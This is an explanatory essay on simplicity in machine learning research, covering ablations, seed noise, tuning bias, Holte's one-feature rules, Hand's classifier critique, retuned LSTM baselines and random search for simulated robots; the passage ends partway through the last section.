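# Simplicity in machine learning research: as a working method and as a sign of progress

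## Two claims about simplicity, and what "simple" means

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer writes. People in the field often recommend simplicity, and they mean at least two things by it. One is advice about method, that researchers should work with simple methods whose effects they can measure, because other people can then trust the results and build on them. Another is a claim about progress, that a field moves forward when somebody replaces a complex approach with a simple one that gives everyone something new to improve.

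People who give the advice sometimes also complain about how simple work is received. Eugene Yan, who blogs about machine learning in practice, writes that reviewers of research papers commonly fault a method for being too simple or for consisting of existing parts. He considers simplicity a strength. The claim about progress is more ambitious and is related to the argument of *The Bitter Lesson*, a well-known 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Both the advice and the claim about progress favor keeping things simple, so it is easy to cite evidence for one as if it supported the other.

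### Training, benchmarks and local optima

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the parameters to improve these predictions. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) implements the whole procedure in 200 lines of Python, for a toy model that learns from about 32,000 first names.

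The toy's tokens are the 26 letters plus a marker for where a name begins and ends. At each step the program takes one name and looks up the probability p that the model gave to each correct next letter. It then computes the loss, the average of −log p over the name. The loss is zero if the model was certain and right every time, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. The program uses calculus to find which direction of small change in each parameter would lower the loss, then adjusts all the parameters accordingly. A model that guesses evenly among 27 tokens has a loss of log 27, about 3.3. After 1,000 steps, the loss of Karpathy's model had fallen to about 2.37, which corresponds to a typical probability of about one in 11 for the correct letter, up from one in 27.

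Compute is the amount of calculation all this takes. Karpathy's script takes about a minute on a laptop, while a leading commercial model, by his account, takes thousands of specialised chips running for months.

Researchers compare methods on benchmarks, each of which is a fixed task and dataset with a fixed way of scoring. They compare a new method with a baseline, which is a simpler or older one. The state of the art is the best published result on a benchmark at a given time. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese language models, the strongest version beat every existing open-source baseline by 20 percentage points on SimpleQA-Verified, a benchmark of general knowledge. This set a new state of the art among open-source models. Such records often hold only within one class of competitors.

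The claim about progress also relies on the idea of a local optimum, a design that no single small change improves, although a quite different design may be better. Suppose a translation system has five parts, each tuned to the quirks of the other four. Replacing any one part lowers the score, so careful experiments that replace one part at a time always favour the existing design. A system with two parts might do better, but researchers can't reach it through such single changes.

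### Why either claim can hold without the other

Karpathy's toy model, *microgpt*, is close to an ideal experimental tool. Anyone who knows some Python can read all of it, run it, change a line and see what happens. In a comment under the published code, a reader with the username chanjoongx reported working out by hand the gradients, which give the direction to nudge each parameter. The reader checked them against brute-force numerical estimates and reported a largest discrepancy of about a billionth. The model will never be state of the art at anything, since it just produces names such as "kamon" and "karai".

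A simple system can also work well without anyone knowing why. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe every deep learning system (one built on neural networks with many layers) by four ingredients: an architecture, a dataset, an objective and a rule for updating the parameters. All four are known, and an experimenter can record every number in the network at every step. Yet they concede that no unified framework explains why trained networks perform as well as they do, and that people found the training methods largely by trial and error. They attribute the difficulty to complexity, because the ingredients are easy to write down but interact in ways that are hard to predict. They still think a theory is coming.

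The two claims may still be connected in practice. A method that many people can read may win because it attracts more people who improve it. That would be a discovery about how fields work, and it would need its own evidence. We can't infer from a list of simple systems that topped benchmarks that simple experiments are more trustworthy, or from many trustworthy small experiments that the systems in them will ever outperform others.

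### The fitted model, the recipe and the explanation

Whether a large language model is simple depends on whether "simple" describes the trained model, the way its developers made it, or the explanation of why it works.

The fitted model, meaning the formula with its parameters set, is enormous. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, has 379 billion parameters, of which roughly 24 billion are active for any one token. That total is about ninety million times the 4,192 parameters in Karpathy's toy model.

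In both claims, a simple method is a training or research recipe with few separately designed parts, few settings to tune and little hand-built knowledge of the subject. A complex method has many interacting parts, settings or hand-built rules. Pretraining, the first stage in making a language model, fits the definition of a simple method well. It has one objective, predicting the next token, and nobody writes in any rules of grammar. Karpathy lists many differences between the 200-line script and ChatGPT and maintains that none of them alters the core algorithm.

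Training after pretraining is more complicated. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists six stages for a model of 16 billion parameters, including an extension to longer texts, fine-tuning on curated examples, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and learns from their scores. In the *K2-Horizon* family, the smallest model, at about one billion parameters, departs furthest from the recipe used for the others. Reinforcement learning on mathematics made its outputs lose variety, so the developers alternated mathematics and coding over four rounds. Then they trained separate specialists, merged them, and refined the result with several teacher models. Even the text length in one stage depended on the model's vocabulary. They used 40,000 tokens instead of 32,000 because this model's smaller vocabulary splits the same text into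 more tokens. So even a small model can have a complicated recipe, and "language models won by being simple" describes pretraining much better than the finished product.

An explanation is simple if a short theory covers the facts. Simon and colleagues point to promising fragments of such a theory, such as scaling laws, which are short formulas for how performance changes as models, data and compute grow, but they call present understanding "primitive". A small model can still be hard to understand. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (2025), Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues mention a one-parameter formula that can trace the outline of an elephant, and a study in which academic economists drew faulty conclusions from a linear regression on one variable.

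A similar divergence appears in philosophers' arguments over Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simpler theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* separates elegance (few and concise principles) from parsimony (few kinds of thing that the theory assumes to exist), and notes that the two typically conflict. Astronomers postulated Neptune before anyone could observe it directly, and the extra planet let them keep the laws of celestial mechanics simple. Pretraining involves a roughly similar trade, adding billions of parameters in return for a recipe with almost no linguistics in it.

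### What to count, and what to take as given

Even for the fitted model alone, different measures of simplicity may rank two networks in opposite orders, as parameter count and compressed size can. Parameter count is the obvious measure, but it can mislead badly. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), models with more parameters can take up less memory after training than models with fewer. The proposed explanation is that extra parameters increase the share of solutions that are flat, meaning that small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss, and flat solutions tend to compress well.

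Dubova and colleagues give a small example from curve-fitting, with polynomials of degree 1, 3, 20 and 1,000 fitted to data from a cubic curve. The cubic and the degree-1,000 polynomial both have low prediction error. Researchers call this pattern double descent, because the error first rises and then falls again as the number of parameters grows. The usual explanation is that the fitting procedure tends to select well-behaved curves from the huge number that match the data. Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, describes a standard formula that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed in 1973 for estimating how well a model will predict. It weighs the model's fit against its number of adjustable parameters. The formula would not lead anyone to expect the degree-1,000 polynomial to predict well, because its penalty on that curve is hundreds of times its penalty on the cubic.

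Other measures are based on the function that the network computes. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) surveys several that are not equivalent, including how rapidly the output varies with the input and how many straight-line pieces make up the function. The length of the shortest description is perhaps the most principled measure, but *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) points out that it is hard to calculate for a neural network. That paper instead approximates the network with a polynomial and uses the polynomial's effective degree, which tracked performance on new data better than some widely used measures did. Researchers have not agreed on a single measure, so a claim that one network is simpler than another is unclear unless it specifies the measure.

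Recipes have a different problem, which is that any count depends on where one starts counting. Karpathy's 200 lines include a homemade routine for the calculus step, because the script uses no outside libraries. An earlier Karpathy project, a complete ChatGPT-style system with a web interface, comes to around 8,000 lines, as Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, reported. But those lines call on PyTorch, a library that does the same calculus in one command, and nobody adds PyTorch's own code to the 8,000. (Nobody adds the Python interpreter to the 200 either.)

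Pretrained models raise the same issue on a much larger scale. Karpathy describes the first step in turning one into a chatbot as replacing the training documents with curated conversations and continuing to train. That recipe fits in one line only if the pretrained model is taken as given. Producing the model takes trillions of tokens of filtered text, a learned vocabulary and finely tuned settings, and a single wrong detail can waste millions of dollars of compute.

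The sensible way to compare two methods is to hold the background fixed, with the same libraries and the same pretrained model, and count only what each method adds. This works less well when the background is itself in dispute, such as when comparing a fine-tuned language model with a small program written from scratch. Either way, counting takes some judgement because, as Dubova and colleagues observe, it is often unclear what counts as a component or how abstract a component may be.

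### A case against simple models

Dubova and colleagues argue that scientists lean too heavily on parsimony. Dubova said in an interview for the Santa Fe Institute's *A sharp look into Ockham's razor* (2025) that scientists had adopted parsimony as an easy tool and had not questioned it enough since. The central worry is misspecification, which means that a model that leaves out something important cannot capture the structure in the data, however much data it gets. For example, simple models of brain recordings can show rhythmic oscillations where activity is only drifting slowly. The link between the price of a LEGO set and the minimum age on its box can come out positive, negative or absent, depending on whether the model includes variables such as the number and weight of the pieces.

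Dubova and colleagues distinguish two kinds of parsimony. A model is parsimonious by constraints if it could fit few different patterns of data, and parsimonious by components if it has few meaningful parts. Both are properties of a model, so the argument does not carry over directly to recipes. One of their opening examples contrasts Chomskyan linguistics, which posits a small set of universal grammatical rules, with a large language model, which starts without strong assumptions about grammar and learns from vast amounts of text. They take the language model's success as evidence in favour of complexity, which is right for fitted models. For recipes, the same example favours simplicity, because linguists have to work out the rules of a grammar and pretraining needs hardly any. They come close to this point in their conclusion, where they suggest calling "the entire modeling process" parsimonious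 or complex instead of the model alone.

Some of the evidence from Dubova and colleagues does bear on recipes. Climate scientists improve their forecasts by combining dozens of models from different research groups, which is a complex method by any measure. Dubova and colleagues also recommend training a large model on the data and then compressing it into a small one, which adds a stage to the recipe.

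One of their results raises a concern about the advice on method. In a computer simulation, scientists who chose experiments based on their current, misspecified models ended up with worse models than scientists who chose experiments at random. Simple models are often misspecified, so they might mislead in the same way, though the simulation did not test this. But Dubova and colleagues also include computer science among the fields that rely on complex models and sometimes overlook simpler alternatives that would be more robust and more accurate.

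## Why simple methods make experiments easier to read

The main reason to work with simple methods is that their results are easier to interpret. If an experimenter changes one thing and the score rises, either the change helped or the run was lucky, most likely. If eight things change at once, the improvement could come from any of them, some combination of them, or luck.

### Working out which part helped

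Suppose a new method adds eight optional parts to a baseline and beats it by 2 points. Each part can be on or off, so there are 2^8 = 256 configurations. Running each configuration five times to average out luck takes 1,280 training runs. A method with two optional parts has four configurations and needs 20 runs.

Researchers rarely do 1,280 runs, so they use ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much it contributes. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes two common patterns. Leave-one-out starts from the full system and removes each part in turn, which takes nine configurations for eight parts. Add-one-in starts from the baseline and adds the parts one after another.

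Both patterns can mislead when parts interact. Here are invented scores for a system with two parts, A and B, under two different assumptions:

| Configuration | A and B do the same job | A and B only work together |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 82 | 82 |
| A alone | 82 | 80 |
| B alone | 82 | 80 |
| Neither | 80 | 80 |

Suppose a method adds two parts to a baseline and gains 2 points. If the parts do the same job, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so a leave-one-out table makes both look useless, even though removing both lowers the score by 2 points. Adding the parts one at a time credits the full gain to whichever part the researcher added first. If the parts only work together, removing either one lowers the score by 2 points, so the leave-one-out table seems to account for 4 points of a 2-point gain.

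Two parts of a system probably overlapped in *Rainbow* (2017), which combined six improvements to a program that learned to play Atari games. One of them, double Q-learning, corrects a tendency to overestimate future rewards, but removing it made little difference to the median score. The program could only predict rewards between −10 and +10, and *Rainbow* suggests that this limit was already holding down overestimates and that double Q-learning might matter more with a wider range. The ablation therefore measured how much double Q-learning helped in that particular system. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that later work on smaller benchmarks found the parts interacting differently.

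Researchers can deal with interactions without running every configuration. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four optional additions to an AI coding agent that writes input files for a geophysics simulator. Of the 16 possible configurations, they ran eight, chosen so that each addition was on in four and off in the other four, and so that the effect of any one addition could be separated from interactions between pairs. They estimated each addition's effect by subtracting the average result of the four configurations without it from the average of the four with it.

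On the easier set of tasks, scored from 0 to 1, three of the four parts changed the score by about 0.01 or less. The fourth, a search tool for the simulator's documentation, lowered it by 0.037. With all four parts on, the agent scored 0.885, compared with 0.910 for the bare agent. On harder tasks the additions helped, mainly by preventing the occasional empty or unreadable file, but a version with two parts scored 0.781 and one with three parts scored 0.783, a difference within the noise. Even in this careful design, two of the parts overlapped because both ran the same file checker, one whenever the agent chose to call it and the other whenever the agent tried to finish. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate for the optional check partly mixes the effects of the two.

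With designs like this, simple methods still have an advantage, but it's smaller than the figure of 256 configurations suggests. The same technique can estimate the separate effects of eight parts from 16 well-chosen configurations if interactions among three or more parts are negligible. Those 16 can't show which pairs of parts interact, so a researcher who wants to know that has to test more configurations.

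The reader also depends on the researcher to show the relevant configurations. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of tests for AI research agents, includes a made-up results table that adds the parts of a method one at a time. The score goes from 61.2 to 66.2 with part A, then to 67.2 with B and 67.7 with C. The table is meant to show that A matters most, but it has no row for B or C alone. In a related task, the agent gets 150 experiment logs and has to judge whether someone left out configurations selectively. Agents often accept the reported results as they stand. A method with two parts has only four configurations, so a missing one is hard to overlook.

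### Luck between runs

Training usually involves random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so the same method with a different seed gets a different score. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their average.

Suppose a researcher runs two methods five times each, and each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The difference between the two averages then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(2/5), or about 0.32 points. If the methods are equally good, the difference will be less than about 0.6 points (1.96 × 0.32) in 95% of such comparisons, so the experiment can't distinguish anything below that threshold from chance. (If the researcher has to estimate the standard deviation from the same ten runs, the threshold is closer to 0.7.) A method that really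 is 0.6 points better will reach the 0.6-point threshold only about half the time. Halving the threshold takes four times as many runs.

The more parts an ablation table tests, the more likely it is to contain a false positive. If eight parts do nothing and the researcher tests each independently at the 95% level, the chance that at least one appears to matter is about one in three. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* therefore advises correcting for the number of comparisons, which raises the threshold for each part.

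Half a point is a fairly low estimate of the noise. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where coding agents try to improve small language models, most standard deviations over three training seeds were between one and three points, and one reached 6.9. With a standard deviation of 2 points and three runs per method, the threshold is about 3.2 points. The noise can also be much lower. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) reports 0.15 points over five seeds on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but those seeds changed only how the model generated its answers, with no retraining.

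*SD-Search* (2026) trained three methods for answering questions with a search engine, using five seeds each. The new method averaged 42.8% correct and an older one 40.4%, both with a standard deviation of 0.8. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 1 point between them, so the 2.4-point gap is hard to put down to luck. The third method averaged 42.9%, too close to the new one to tell from these runs which is better.

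Researchers who don't rerun an experiment with different seeds can draw false conclusions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a project on training language models to reason in Greek, reports that rerunning with three seeds invalidated five conclusions that the researchers had already written down. Differences in accuracy between single runs were noise. Some other measurements varied little across the same seeds and were more reliable. The models reasoned in Greek every time, and the average length of the reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words.

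Simple methods make noise easier to deal with because they have fewer configurations to test. With a budget of 100 runs, a researcher can run all four configurations of a two-part method 25 times each, but can't run all 256 configurations of an eight-part method even once. Simple methods aren't necessarily less noisy, though. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on the same mathematics questions with 20 different seeds and no retraining, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The noise was worst on two competition benchmarks with 30 and 40 questions, where a single answer moves the score by 2.5 to 3.3 points however many parts the training recipe has.

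### Tuning that looks like progress

Most methods have settings that the researcher chooses, such as how far to move the parameters at each training step. Tuning means trying several values and keeping the best. Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good settings, runs each once, and reports the highest score. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest will be about 0.9 points above the mean on average, because the largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The new method would then appear to beat an equally good baseline that was run only once by about 0.9 points on average.

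Tuning the baseline a little doesn't fix this. The best of five trials is about 0.6 points above average, so the method with 20 trials still comes out ahead by more than 0.3 points. Rerunning the winning setting with fresh seeds and reporting only the new runs removes the part of the gain that came from luck. The real benefit of well-chosen settings remains, so a fair comparison also has to give both methods similar tuning effort.

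Two methods are easier to compare when they have few settings to tune. With three candidate values per setting, two settings have nine combinations and eight settings have 6,561. A researcher can try all nine for both methods. With 6,561, the result depends on which combinations the researcher tried and how many, and papers often don't report that.

Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing one setting, how randomly a model picks its words, could move scores by up to 15 points. They recommend tuning such settings separately for every model and using at least ten seeds on small benchmarks. When they did this themselves, several published gains disappeared. One group had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points from reinforcement learning on a small model. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, one of that group's models averaged 28.9% in the new tests, against 28.7% for its base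 model. A different model built from the same base reached 37.0% and kept its gains on other benchmarks too.

Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt wrote in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) that papers too often propose many changes without proper ablations when just one is responsible for the improvement. This makes the researchers look as though they did more work when they did less, and it leads readers to copy all the changes. Some papers also credited the architecture for gains that came from tuning. Lipton and Steinhardt blame this partly on reviewers, who reward technical novelty, and suggest that reviewers ask whether they would have accepted the paper if the work had been worse. For example, a paper with one simple idea that helps and two that failed should rank above a paper that combines all three and reports the same improvement.

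Lipton and Steinhardt call ablation neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and recommend also studying a system's errors and checking how it behaves under other settings. They take seriously the objection that clean experiments slow a field down. The 2012 paper that started the boom in deep learning for images introduced several techniques with no ablations, and some of them later proved unnecessary. But the experiments were so expensive, and the result so large, that waiting for ablations was perhaps not worth it. I think this is the right exception, because a very large gain is clearly not noise, even if nobody knows yet which part produced it.

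### Holte's one-feature rules

The best-known early argument for starting simple comes from *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (Holte, 1993), which tested a program called 1R on what were then standard benchmarks. 1R bases every prediction on a single feature of the data. One dataset records how 435 members of the US Congress voted on 16 issues, and the task is to guess each member's party. For each issue, 1R makes a rule that matches each possible vote (yes, no or missing) with the more common party among members who voted that way in the training data. It then keeps the one rule of the 16 that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data.

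Numerical features, such as a patient's age, need an extra step because almost every example could have a different value. 1R divides the range into intervals, and each one except the last must contain more than a threshold number of examples of the same class. Holte set the threshold at six for most datasets. Without it, 1R could make an interval for every patient and memorise the training data.

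Holte compared 1R with C4.5, a leading program for learning decision trees. A decision tree asks a sequence of questions in which each question depends on the previous answers, so it can combine many features. There were 16 datasets, including two modified versions of others, and they ranged from 47 soybean plants to 8,124 mushrooms. For each one, Holte trained both programs on a random two-thirds of the examples, tested them on the rest, and averaged over 25 repetitions. These are some of the results, as percentages correct, next to the score from always guessing the most common class:

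| Dataset | Most common class | 1R | C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional votes | 61.4 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| Iris flowers | 33.3 | 93.5 | 93.8 |
| Mushrooms | 51.8 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Thyroid disease | 95.2 | 97.2 | 99.1 |
| Breast cancer | 70.3 | 68.7 | 72.0 |
| Soybean disease | 36.2 | 81.0 | 97.5 |
| Chess endgames | 52.2 | 67.6 | 99.2 |

Across all 16 datasets, 1R was 5.7 points behind on average, or 3.1 points without the soybean and chess datasets. People in the field had not expected the gap to be so small. On the voting data, a more elaborate system from an earlier study had produced a tree with 12 leaves and 88.2% accuracy, well below 1R's accuracy using a single vote.

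The results reflect the datasets at least as much as the methods. On breast cancer, 1R did worse than always guessing the most common class, and C4.5 beat that guess by less than 2 percentage points, so their scores were close because neither had learned much. A gap in points can also understate a difference. On the thyroid data, 1R misclassified 2.8% of cases and C4.5 0.9%, about a third as many, which would matter to a doctor. A published reply, *In Defense of C4.5*, argued that the small gap between the programs was still significant.

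Holte also asked how much 1R could improve by choosing better among its own candidate rules. To find an upper limit, he picked whichever rule did best on the test data. That brought the average to within 2.1 points of C4.5, and to within 0.3 without the chess data. But as with tuning, the best of many results on a small test set could easily be lucky. The labor negotiations dataset has 57 examples, so each test set had about 19, and Holte was choosing from up to 16 rules. The score there rose from 71.5% to 87.4%, ten points above C4.5. Holte called the limit "rather optimistic", and it is best read only as a limit.

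Holte drew what he called the "simplicity first" methodology from these results. Researchers at the time usually let a program search an enormous space of possible rules, including very complicated ones, and worked on better ways to steer the search. Holte proposed starting with a small space of simple rules and enlarging it only to fix a specific weakness. If the program can search the small space thoroughly and the best rule is still not good enough, the researcher knows that more complexity is needed. If a complicated program does badly, the researcher can't tell whether it missed a better simple rule. Small spaces are also easier to analyse mathematically, and Holte expected most of what researchers learned in them about problems such as missing values to carry over to larger spaces.

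Looking back in *Elaboration on Two Points*, Holte (2006) wrote that a responsible experimenter begins with the simplest rules and moves to more complex ones only if the simple ones prove unacceptable. His follow-up study with Auer and Maass had allowed trees with two levels of questions, which beat C4.5 on four of 15 datasets. Holte took the figures as evidence that extra complexity brings diminishing returns in many domains. On four of the 15, however, the second level added more accuracy than the first. For chess endgames, the first question added 13.9 points and the second another 20.8. Features can interact, as the parts of a system can, so someone who stopped after a disappointing first level would have missed most of the improvement.

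Holte's datasets were small tables of data, and he excluded "hard" problems such as predicting the structure of proteins, which deep neural networks later handled well. So his results don't show that simple rules will do well on today's problems. But the habit of running simple rules first has lasted. Weka, an open-source machine learning toolkit, includes 1R under the name OneR, with Holte's minimum of six as the default. Later researchers ran similar tests of simple baselines against much larger systems, and an interpretability team at Google DeepMind adopted a comparable principle under the name "method minimalism".

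### Surprising results need believable methods

Simplicity also affects whether other people accept a result. The sociologist Matthew Salganik argues in *Bit by Bit*, a book on social research in the digital age, that complex research can never convince anyone of something surprising. A researcher who gets an unexpected result from a very complicated method will probably doubt the method rather than accept the result. Other people, who haven't spent months with the code, are even more likely to doubt it.

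Suppose, for example, that a reader thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and then a study reports that it is true. The study would certainly detect the effect if the claim were true, but its method is complex, and the reader thinks it has a 20% chance of reporting a false claim as true. Out of 100 such claims, the study would report all ten true ones as true, along with 18 of the 90 false ones. The reader should now give the claim a probability of 10/28, or 36%. With a simple method that made this mistake only 2% of the time, the probability would be 85%.

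Given the same numbers, Salganik's "never" is too strong. Going from 10% to 36% is a real change in belief, and a second team with different code could raise the probability further. In machine learning, anyone can also check some surprising results without understanding the method. The 2012 image paper's method had many parts, but its much better score on a public benchmark convinced people well before anyone had worked out the reasons for it. Salganik's argument therefore applies more strongly to explanations of why a method works than to claims that it works.

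Salganik also warns against confusing simple research with easy research. Simple research is often harder, because it requires finding data that naturally fit the question.

### Metrics that can register small gains

A simple method's results are easy to interpret only if the metric is meaningful. Measurement is central to *A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field*, a 2022 post by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside. They argue that a clear metric lets researchers compare approaches directly and detect minor improvements, which then accumulate. They distrust metrics that depend on human ratings because these are slow, expensive and often noisier.

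The companion piece, the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, recommends making a benchmark large enough to detect a 1% improvement reliably, which usually means at least a few thousand test examples. The benchmark should also summarise performance in as few numbers as possible, have a clear floor and ceiling, and stay the same long enough for people to compare results over time.

Larger tests have less sampling error. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, the sampling error is about 7 points on a test of 30 questions and about 0.7 points on a test of 3,000. Even 3,000 questions are too few to detect a one-point improvement reliably if the two methods answer different questions, because their scores would have to differ by about 2 points to rule out sampling error as a likely explanation. Giving both methods the same questions and comparing their answers one by one helps,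 because neither can benefit from an easier set.

Small gains matter because they make up most of step-by-step improvement. Ten changes worth 0.3 points each add up to 3 points. If the experiment can't detect gains below 0.6 points, a researcher has little basis for deciding which of the ten to keep. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, detecting a 0.3-point gain takes about 22 runs per method, which is practical only if each run takes little compute.

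A commenter on the Hendrycks and Woodside post objected that its advice was a poor guide to making AI systems safe. The commenter argued that the advice amounts to finding good metrics for safe behaviour, while the dangerous failures may be ones no benchmark measures. In the commenter's view, people need theory that explains why the techniques work to find those failures. The commenter admitted that "metrics suffice" was something of a caricature of the post.

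Woodside replied that the post was about how machine learning research makes progress, and that other posts in the series dealt with safety. He wrote that mathematical theory had contributed little to making deep learning systems more capable, which is a reason to expect little from it for safety too. He agreed that people should work on theory despite that record if iterative engineering could never make systems safe, but he didn't accept that premise. The commenter answered that theorists had predicted some failures before they appeared in real systems, and that plenty of people were already doing iterative engineering.

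The reply is a reasonable account of which research styles have produced capable systems, but it doesn't explain how anyone would find out that a metric had missed something important. Hendrycks and Woodside concede that researchers can game a benchmark and that solving one doesn't mean solving the underlying problem. More runs and methods with fewer parts make the measurement more precise, but they can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing.

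*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) argues that commonly used fixed benchmarks have doubtful validity, and that metrics should reflect performance in real use and be refined repeatedly, as safety tests are in aerospace and pharmaceuticals. Such refinement makes it harder to track progress over time. Researchers can measure five years of progress if the questions stay the same, but the test may gradually become less relevant to what people use the systems for. If the questions change every year, scores from different years are no longer comparable unless someone reruns the old methods on the new test, which takes much less work when those methods are simple.

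## What happened when simple baselines were tested against complex methods

Rerunning old methods shows whether newer ones were really better. Since Holte tested one-feature rules in 1993, several researchers have carefully tuned a simple or older method and compared it with the methods that had supposedly replaced it. The newer methods' advantage usually shrank and sometimes disappeared.

### Hand's diminishing returns

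In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), the statistician David Hand argued that simple models capture most of the achievable accuracy in classification, where a program sorts items into known classes. He argued that the remaining gain is often so small that ordinary changes in the real problem wipe it out.

Part of the reason is that useful measurements tend to overlap. Suppose several measurements each have correlation τ with the quantity to predict and correlation ρ with one another. Hand's formula then simplifies to dτ²/(1 + (d − 1)ρ), the share of the variance that d measurements explain together. If τ and ρ are both 0.5, one measurement explains 25%. A second adds about 8 percentage points, a third about 4 and a fourth 2.5, even though each would explain 25% alone.

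Hand picked ten datasets at random from a larger collection. On each one, he compared the error rate of linear discriminant analysis, a classic method that separates classes with straight boundaries, with the lowest error rate he could find in the literature. He measured both as improvements over always guessing the most common class. The linear method achieved between 85% and 100% of the best method's improvement, and more than 90% on seven of the ten datasets.

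As with Holte's thyroid data, such percentages can hide a large difference in errors. On an image segmentation dataset, guessing was wrong 76% of the time, the linear method 8.3% and the best method 1.4%. The linear method therefore achieved 91% of the possible improvement but made nearly six times as many errors as the best method. Hand credited this objection to Willi Sauerbrei in the paper and replied that small differences in error rate may vanish once a classifier is used outside the laboratory.

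Hand's best example is a set of 92,258 customers who took two-year loans from a British bank. He trained a decision tree and a linear discriminant on every other customer among the first 5,000, then tested both on customers not used in training, up to the 60,000th. The tree did better at first, but its advantage had begun to fade by about the 40,000th customer. The bank could not have used either model until about then, because it takes two years to find out who repays.

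Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, replied that methods can be overhyped and still be important progress, and that classification had advanced substantially over the previous ten years. Hand, in *Rejoinder*, suggested that they broadly agreed and differed mainly in how optimistically they described the same situation. He accepted Friedman's example of a program that reads zip codes, where the ratio of error rates might be a sensible measure and the data hardly change over time. Stine, in *Comment*, agreed with many of the criticisms but had expected more examples of complex models failing. Holte added that researchers can manage some of the uncertainty. If they don't know how costly each kind of mistake will be, they can plot two classifiers' expected costs across all the possibilities and see where each one does better.

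The zip-code example proved important because deep networks later far outperformed linear classifiers on handwritten digits, photographs and speech, which change much less than loan applicants do. Hand's argument still applies well to small tables of data about people whose behaviour changes.

### Retuned language models

An LSTM is a neural network design from 1997 that reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. By 2017 researchers had published more elaborate designs with better scores. One was the recurrent highway network, which passes its memory through several processing steps for each word. Another came from an automated search over thousands of candidate designs.

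Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared all three designs using the same code and the same number of parameters. An automatic tuner chose six or seven settings for each model, such as the step size and how often to switch off parts of the network during training. For one LSTM it took about 1,500 trials. The score is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. Lower is better. These are results for models with 24 to 28 million parameters:

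| Design | Penn Treebank, earlier result | Penn Treebank, retuned | Wikitext-2, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| Design from automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

After tuning, the LSTM, the oldest design, scored best on both datasets. With 10 million parameters, it reached a perplexity of 59.6 on Penn Treebank, better than the published score of the searched design with 54 million. From repeated runs, Melis and colleagues estimated that a gap of 1.0 is statistically robust, so the LSTM's lead of 1.4 over the searched design is real but not large. On a third dataset, where the models predicted single characters, the LSTM and the highway network were almost equal, and both were slightly behind the best published result. The earlier highway network had trained for about ten times as long.

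Melis and colleagues used the same tuner on all three designs, but the LSTM improved the most. They couldn't rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs, but thought it more likely that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it thoroughly, which is hard to avoid while developing a method.

Stephen Merity, whose team tuned a standard LSTM to 57.3 on Penn Treebank at about the same time, gave a blunter explanation in the essay *Backing off towards simplicity*. He wrote that researchers optimise their own models aggressively and neglect the baseline, because a better baseline may make their contribution look smaller. They often copy the baseline's score from an earlier paper.

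*Assessing Language Models with Scaling Properties* (2018) describes a state-of-the-art model built by adding a new output stage to Merity's LSTM. But within a few years, the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, replaced LSTMs. Melis and colleagues had corrected the ranking of three similar designs, but their experiment didn't include the Transformer and had no bearing on it.

### Random search for simulated robots

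A common set of reinforcement learning benchmarks rewards simulated bodies for moving forward in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. At each moment, the program receives the body's state, such as its joint angles and speeds, and chooses the forces to apply. By 2018, most leading methods used complicated procedures to train neural networks to choose these forces.

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, used a single matrix M, so that each force is just a weighted sum of the state's components. To improve M, the program draws N random matrices δ. It tries out M + νδ and M − νδ for each one, where ν is a small number, and records the total rewards r₊ and r₋. Then it updates M:

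M ← M + (α / bσ) × Σ (r₊ − r₋) δ

If moving towards δ produced a higher reward than moving away from it, the update shifts M towards δ in proportion to the difference. The step size is α, and the sum covers the b directions with the highest rewards.

The basic version of this algorithm is at least 50 years old. Mania and colleagues made three additions:

- They divided by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards in that step. Without this, steps late in training on the humanoid body would have been about a thousand times larger than at the start.
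- They rescaled the components of the state to similar ranges. They couldn't train the humanoid otherwise.
- They dropped the least promising directions, which cut the number of trials for a four-legged body called Ant from about 60,500 to 20,800.

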